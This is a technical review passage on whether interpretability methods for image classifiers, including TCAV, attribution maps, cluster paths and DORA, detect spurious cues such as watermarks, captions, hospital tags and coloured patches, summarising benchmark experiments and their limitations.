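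Researchers do not know how often convolutional networks rely on suppressors. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, looked for the effect with translucent watermarks on pictures of cats and dogs. In one training set, the watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. Networks trained on it had an AUC of 0.92 on similar pictures and 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on both animals. In a second set, the watermark partly covered half the pictures of each animal, so a network might learn to detect it in order to discount it. Networks trained on that set had an AUC of about 0.89 whether the test pictures had informative watermarks, uninformative ones or none. They had clearly not learned to treat the watermark as a sign of a dog, but their scores would be much the same whether they subtracted the watermark or ignored it.

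## Do explanation methods find a spurious feature planted on purpose?

To check an explanation of a network's answers, researchers need to know what the network uses, and for ordinary networks that is rarely known. They therefore plant a cue. They train a network on pictures in which, for example, a caption correlates with the label, measure how the network's answers change when they remove the caption, and check whether an explanation method agrees with that measurement.

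This reference is only approximate, because removing a caption shows how much the whole caption matters but not how much each of its pixels should count.

Most of these experiments have tested attribution maps or concept vectors. An attribution map is a heatmap of one picture that marks the pixels that most affected the output.

### Testing with concept vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, used concept vectors to test whether a class score responds to a concept. They call the method TCAV, for testing with concept activation vectors. To test whether stripes matter for "zebra", it works as follows:

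1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, and record their activations at one layer. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets. The concept vector v is the direction at right angles to the boundary, pointing towards the striped pictures.
2. For each zebra picture x, compute the derivative of the zebra score along that direction, S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v. Here f(x) is the layer's activations and h is the zebra score as a function of them. If S(x) is positive, a small step towards "striped" raises the score.
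3. Calculate the share of zebra pictures for which S(x) is positive. This share is the TCAV score.
4. Repeat the procedure with other random pictures, typically 500 times. Keep the concept only if a t-test shows that the average TCAV score differs from 0.5.

The TCAV score depends on the sign of S(x) but not its size. In the earlier two-unit bird classifier, with the weights (2, 3) and the vector (0, 1) for a water background, S(x) is 3 for every picture, so the TCAV score for "waterbird" is 1. With the weights (2, 0.01), S(x) is only 0.01 and the background hardly affects any answer, but the TCAV score is still 1. A high score shows that a concept raises the class score in most pictures, but not by how much.

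Kim and colleagues applied the method to two ImageNet networks, GoogLeNet and Inception V3. Red mattered for "fire engine", stripes for "zebra" and huskies for "dogsled". The concept "female" was highly relevant to "apron", although neither network had been trained to recognise gender.

For "dumbbell", they collected 30 pictures of each concept with an image search engine. "Arms" came out as more important than the other concepts they tried. They present this as quantitative confirmation of Google's synthesised images of dumbbells with arms attached. The result comes closer than those images to testing whether the network uses arms, because it measures how the dumbbell score responds to a change in the activations. But they didn't remove arms from any pictures, and the "arms" vector may represent more than arms.

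The t-test in the last step is also less strict than it looks. Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, tried it on combinations that should be unrelated, such as textures for "great white shark" and colours for "apron", and every result was significant. They traced this to the scores of meaningless vectors, which vary more than the t-test assumes. When they compared each score with those of vectors fitted to shuffled labels, and corrected for the number of tests, no false positives remained. The t-test therefore can't filter out much, even though they chose the combinations by intuition and a few may actually be related.

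### Captions on zebras, cabs and cucumbers

To check TCAV against a known answer, Kim and colleagues captioned photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with the class name, written at the bottom of the image. With probability p, they replaced the name with a random word, such as "rabbit". They trained four networks, each with a different p, including 0 (no captions replaced) and 1 (all captions replaced).

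The researchers used accuracy on pictures without captions as their reference. If accuracy stayed high, the network had learned to recognise the object, and if it fell, the network had depended on the caption. They then fitted one concept vector for the objects in each class and another for its captions. For the caption vectors, they used pictures in which they had shuffled all pixels outside the caption.

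For cabs, the networks relied more on the picture than on the caption at every value of p, even when the caption was always correct. For cucumbers, their reliance on the picture varied, and accuracy without captions rose as the captions became less reliable. The TCAV scores closely matched these results. The score for the picture was high for cabs throughout, and for cucumbers it rose with accuracy.

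This is good evidence for the method, though it comes from only four networks and three classes. The reference also measures only whether a network can recognise the picture without a caption. A network could recognise every uncaptioned cab and still answer "cucumber" when a cab carries the wrong caption. Testing the networks on conflicting captions would have shown this.

Kim and colleagues then asked 50 crowd workers to judge the same thing from attribution maps for the networks trained at p = 0 and p = 1. The maps came from two common methods. SmoothGrad averages the gradient of the class score over many noisy copies of the picture, and integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the picture. In each task, a worker saw four pictures with their maps and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network.

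The workers identified the more important of the two 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were about as confident when wrong as when right. For cabs, they thought the network trained with reliable captions relied more on the caption, but the opposite was true. They saw no difference for the network trained with random captions, although those captions carried no information about the class.

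The comparison favours TCAV somewhat. The researchers gave TCAV the two concepts to compare and read its scores as numbers, whereas the workers had to interpret pictures. The maps may have contained information that people couldn't see.

### Pasted objects with known importance

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, scored the maps by calculation instead of using human readers. They pasted ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, into ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests, making 1,000 pictures for each of the 100 combinations. They trained one ResNet-50 to name the object and another to name the scene, then checked what each network used. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

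| Test pictures | Object network | Scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object in a scene | 91.1 | 94.0 |
| Object on grey | 93.1 | 9.8 |
| Scene without the object | 9.7 | 95.5 |

The object network relies entirely on the object, which is irrelevant to the other network, so a good map should highlight the object far more for the object network than for the other. This comparison doesn't require knowing exactly how much each pixel should count. TCAV showed the largest difference between the two networks, closely followed by GradCAM, which builds its map from the last convolutional layer rather than the pixels.

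They also trained ten scene networks with a dog as the cue. The dog appeared in every picture of a bamboo forest and in every picture of zero to nine other scene classes, depending on the network. Removing the dog lowered accuracy on bamboo forests by 14 to 21 points when it appeared in up to six classes, but made almost no difference when it appeared in seven or more. The results of TCAV and GradCAM followed this pattern, while those of the other methods changed much less. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes the gradient back to the pixels, showed the dog's outline for every network.

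In another test, Yang and Kim adjusted the pixels of a dog until pasting it into a scene left the network's output almost unchanged. For more than 80% of the pictures, most kinds of map still gave the dog's region much more weight than the same region had without the dog. Only GradCAM and the plain gradient mostly avoided this. Some methods multiply the gradient by the pixel values, so a conspicuous object tends to stand out in their maps whether or not it affects the output.

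Some of this highlighting may be right. The dog's net effect was close to zero, but some of its pixels may have raised the score while others lowered it. Yang and Kim's maps kept only the positive contributions, so they would show the pixels that raised the score and leave out those that lowered it. A suppressor variable raises a similar difficulty, since a network can use it even though it is unrelated to the label.

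The plain gradient did well on this test but poorly when Yang and Kim compared networks, so the best method depends on what the map is for.

### Cues that nobody suspects

The researchers in these experiments knew which spurious feature to look for, but a developer inspecting a finished network usually doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied the developer's situation using hand X-rays labelled by stage of bone development, knee X-rays labelled by severity of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds.

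They planted one of three cues in a single class: a small hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. To confirm that a network used the cue, they took pictures that it had assigned to other classes, added the cue, and calculated

spurious score = share of these pictures that the network now assigns to the cue's class.

They compared cue-reliant networks, which scored above 0.85, with clean networks, which scored below 0.1 for every cue and class.

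Adebayo and colleagues then scored four kinds of attribution map by their visual similarity to other maps. On their scale, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate, and above 0.75 high. These are the results for hand X-rays:

| Comparison | Cue | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue-reliant network, picture with the cue, against an ideal map of the cue alone | Tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
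| | Blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Cue-reliant against clean network, pictures without the cue | Tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| | Blur | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |

When a picture contained the tag, the maps of a tag-reliant network pointed to it. The maps largely missed the blur, even though the networks depended on it just as heavily. A blurred background has no outline to highlight, and someone who sees a map spread over the background may not guess that the problem is its sharpness.

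The lower half of the table covers the case where a developer has only pictures without the cue. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give no warning in this case. Most of the maps differed considerably between the two networks, but these low similarities are hard to interpret because two clean networks might also produce different maps, and the table has no such comparison. Even a real difference would not show the developer that a hospital tag was the cause.

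The maps also gave false positives. For dog pictures with a tag, the plain-gradient maps of clean networks had a similarity of 0.76 to the ideal map of the tag, compared with 0.71 for networks that relied on the tag. A developer who saw the tag highlighted could not have told whether the network relied on it.

TCAV did better on false alarms, and when Adebayo and colleagues tested for each cue by name, it detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. When they tested only medically relevant concepts, such as particular bones of the hand, the scores did not differ significantly between clean and cue-reliant networks. So TCAV could confirm that a network relied on a visible cue only if researchers already suspected that cue and tested for it.

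They also ranked training pictures by their estimated influence on the network's error for a given test picture. If the test picture had a tag, more of the top-ranked training pictures had one too. But to discover the tag this way, someone would have to choose a test picture with a tag and then notice what the training pictures had in common.

Finally, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some were warned about possible spurious cues. The table gives median ratings.

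| Explanation shown | No warning: clean network | No warning: cue-reliant network | Warning: clean network | Warning: cue-reliant network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

People rejected the cue-reliant network only if they had been warned and shown TCAV scores. Without a warning, SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered the median rating from 4 to 3, which is closer to rejection but only the middle of the scale.

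*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the way Adebayo and colleagues scored the methods and proposes a measure for comparing different types of explanation. It finds that explanations often contain information about a spurious cue, but in a form that people often can't see. This fits the ratings above and may explain why the crowd workers did so poorly with the caption maps.

### What a concept vector stands for

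A concept vector can represent more than its name suggests. The "car" vector, for example, also partly represented roads. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, studied this with Elements, a dataset of computer-drawn shapes whose colour, texture, size and position they could set.

In one version, every combination of colour and shape was equally common, and the vectors for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive association. In another, only triangles were red, but triangles also came in every other colour, and the two vectors were somewhat similar. When red and triangle always occurred together, the vectors were almost as similar as two vectors for the same concept.

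This changed the TCAV scores. Colour is irrelevant to the class "striped triangles", but in the version where only triangles were red, "red" got a high score, alongside "striped" and "triangle". The network correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures that contained a striped triangle, so Nicolson and colleagues think it unlikely that it used red. Perfect accuracy shows only that red wasn't necessary for the right answers, since the colour could have slightly affected the network's output without changing any of them. Still, the similarity between the vectors is enough to explain the high score.

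The same doubt applies to the dumbbell result. If arms and dumbbells usually appear together in the training photographs, the vector for "arms" may point partly towards dumbbells. Moving along it would then raise the dumbbell score even if the network did not use arms. TCAV is therefore least reliable for strongly correlated features, which are the ones people most want to test.

Scores can also conflict between layers. For one class in Elements, the concept "cross" had a positive influence at one layer and a negative influence at the next, although linear probes recognised the shapes with over 93% accuracy at every layer. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, stripes seemed to matter for "tiger" at a late layer but not at earlier ones.

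Part of the reason is mathematical. Suppose a step along a concept vector adds 2 to a unit's input, and the unit then sets negative values to zero. If the input was 1, the output rises from 1 to 3, but if it was −3, the output stays at 0. The step's effect therefore differs between pictures, and no single vector in the next layer can reproduce it for all of them.

A concept vector's score can also depend on where the concept appears in the examples used to fit it. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to recognise striped triangles on the left of a picture. Vectors fitted to examples with stripes or triangles on the left got high scores, while those fitted to examples with them on the right often did no better than random vectors. The researchers recommend testing several layers, checking how similar the vectors of related concepts are, and plotting which parts of the picture contribute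 most to a vector.

### Searching without a named concept

Several methods look for suspicious features that the user hasn't named in advance. An early one, ACE, cuts pictures into segments and treats each group of similar segments as a concept. Adebayo and colleagues tried its segmentation step on their planted cues. It isolated the hospital tag in only 25% of the pictures and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

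In *Cluster Paths*, Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025) group whole pictures by how a network processes them. They sort the activations at each of several layers into a few clusters and record which cluster a picture falls into at each layer. This sequence of clusters is the picture's *cluster path*. A person can look through the pictures that share a path to see what they have in common.

For a test, they used CIFAR-10 photographs of cats and dogs and gave 90% of the cats a red patch and 90% of the dogs a blue one. A small convolutional network reached 96.5% accuracy on similar pictures and 54% when the patch colours were random, so it had learned little about the animals. Three paths covered almost all of the 10,000 pictures they examined:

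| Pictures on the path | Cats | Dogs | Patch colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,578 | 52 | 4,526 | 4,576 blue, 2 red |
| 4,572 | 4,531 | 41 | 4,567 red, 5 other |
| 847 | 416 | 431 | mixed |

The paths follow the patch rather than the animal. At least 50 of the 52 cats on the "dog" path had a blue patch. Attribution maps also worked here, with almost all of the weight on the red or blue square. They worked better than in the caption experiment, probably because this network relied almost entirely on a single compact cue.

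*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) uses a network's mistakes to rank its features. The method splits the activations of image patches into about ten recurring patterns, which serve as concepts. For each misclassified picture, it keeps the network's weights fixed and changes the activations by one step in the direction that would reduce the error. It then checks which concepts the step switched on or off.

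Suppose the network calls a waterbird on land a landbird. The bird's own features are already in the picture, so what the network lacks for the right answer is mostly water, and the correction should add it. If the network instead calls a landbird on water a waterbird, the correction should remove the water. The score of a concept for a class is

S = ½ (E_missed + E_wrong).

E_missed is how often the correction switches the concept on minus how often it switches it off, in pictures of the class that the network missed. E_wrong is how often the correction switches the concept off minus how often it switches it on, in pictures the network wrongly assigned to the class. The method needs correct class labels but not background labels.

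On Waterbirds, concepts with a score above 0.55 mostly showed background. Suppressing the top-ranked concepts without retraining raised accuracy in the worst group by up to 17.9 points, which is evidence that the network used them. However, the method depends on mistakes, and it would have few to learn from if bird and background always matched.

### From planted cues to natural ones

Success on a planted cue is weak evidence that a method will find a natural one. Yang and Kim say this about their own benchmark, but add that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones too. Planted cues are usually compact and look the same in every picture, whereas natural features are often spread out, variable and mixed with the object. Experimenters also tend to study networks that depend heavily on the planted cue.

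Vitry and colleagues applied the same method to both kinds. Besides Waterbirds, they used photographs of celebrities, where the label is blond hair and the accompanying feature is gender. They measured how well the flagged concepts matched the known feature, from 0 (no association) to 1 (a perfect match). The average was 0.39 for backgrounds in Waterbirds, compared with 0.15 for other concepts. For gender it was only 0.16, compared with 0.12.

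Suppressing the flagged concepts still raised worst-group accuracy on the celebrity photographs by up to 10.4 points. The method had apparently found something the network used, though not quite what people call gender. Part of the difference may come from tuning, since Vitry and colleagues chose the patch size and the number of concepts using the known backgrounds in Waterbirds, then reused those settings for the celebrity photographs.

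Kroeger and Bindschaedler also tested celebrity photographs, with less clear results. In a network that classifies hair colour, one path contained mostly photographs of women with dark blond hair against warm, earth-coloured backgrounds, along with some brown-haired people whom the network had labelled blond. Another path grouped grey-haired men in suits. They infer that backgrounds and clothing influenced the network's answers, but they did not change either one to find out, whereas randomising the colours had settled the question for the coloured patches.

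Natural cues that resemble planted ones are easier to find. The source tag that heatmaps revealed on horse pictures was small and always in about the same place. *S²COPE* (2026) reports a similar case in photographs of skin lesions, where coloured stickers often accompany harmless lesions. A system built on a vision-language model produced concepts such as "green circular patch" without being told about the stickers. Pasting a sticker onto pictures of malignant lesions that the classifier had identified correctly made it misclassify 74.9% of them. Retraining on data filtered with these concepts reduced this to 59.9%, so most of the sticker's effect remained even after the cue was found.

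*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) reports that an automatic search in a vision transformer found spurious features for "freight car" and "hummingbird". Neuhaus and colleagues had already found that convolutional networks rely on graffiti to recognize freight cars and on bird feeders to recognize hummingbirds.

Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022), in *DORA*, searched for natural features and also ran a planted test. Their method, which needs no photographs, synthesises images for every unit in a layer, measures how strongly the other units respond to them, and flags units that behave unlike the rest. For the test, they trained a ResNet-18 on 200 classes of ordinary photographs and ten classes of handwritten digits, then tried to pick out the digit units. Across five ways of detecting outliers, the AUC averaged 0.89 with one measure of distance between units and 0.76 with another.

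Bykov and colleagues then applied the method to ordinary ImageNet networks. In a ResNet-18, it flagged a unit whose synthesised images resembled Chinese characters. ImageNet has no class for writing, but some of its photographs, especially of cartons, carry Chinese watermarks. To check what the unit detected, they pasted random characters onto photographs. The unit's activation distinguished the altered photographs from the originals with an AUC of 0.94.

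In another network, DenseNet-121, they found a unit that detected Latin text, but only after they raised the share of flagged units from 1% to 3.5%. The unit's AUC for text fell only from 0.84 to 0.81 when they trained the whole network further on chest X-rays, so the medical network still contained a text detector learned from ImageNet. They did not test whether the detector affected the diagnoses.
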